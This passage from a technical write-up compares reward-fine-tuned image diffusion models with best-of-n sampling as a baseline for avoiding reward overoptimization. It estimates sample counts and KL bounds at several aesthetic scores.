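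Shen and colleagues come closer to a human evaluation at equal reward, because their ReFL and DRaFT-LV models had almost the same HPSv2.1 score. Annotators rated more of DRaFT-LV's images excellent, but both methods use reward backpropagation, so this doesn't show which approach damages images most.

### Where best-of-n would fit

Best-of-n would be easy to add to the comparison at an aesthetic score of 6.0. Yan and colleagues' base model averaged 5.51. If the standard deviation within a prompt is again 0.33 points and scores are Gaussian, the best of nine images would average about 6.0. The KL divergence from the base model would be at most 1.31 nats, and no flaw could become more than nine times as common as in the base model's images. None of the trained models in the table has such a guarantee, so best-of-9 would be a useful baseline for any method claimed to avoid overoptimization at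 this score.

The number of images needed rises quickly after that. Matching the score of 6.44 that DDPO reaches after 200 epochs would take about 700 images per prompt, and matching the 7.22 of DRaFT and DAS would take about 30 million. Researchers therefore have to compare best-of-n with training at a modest reward, where even DDPO does fairly little damage by most measures.

Bhatnagar's 2026 experiment compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but it measures whether images match their prompts. The same design could compare damage if people also counted artifacts in each method's images at a success rate both can reach, such as 60%.
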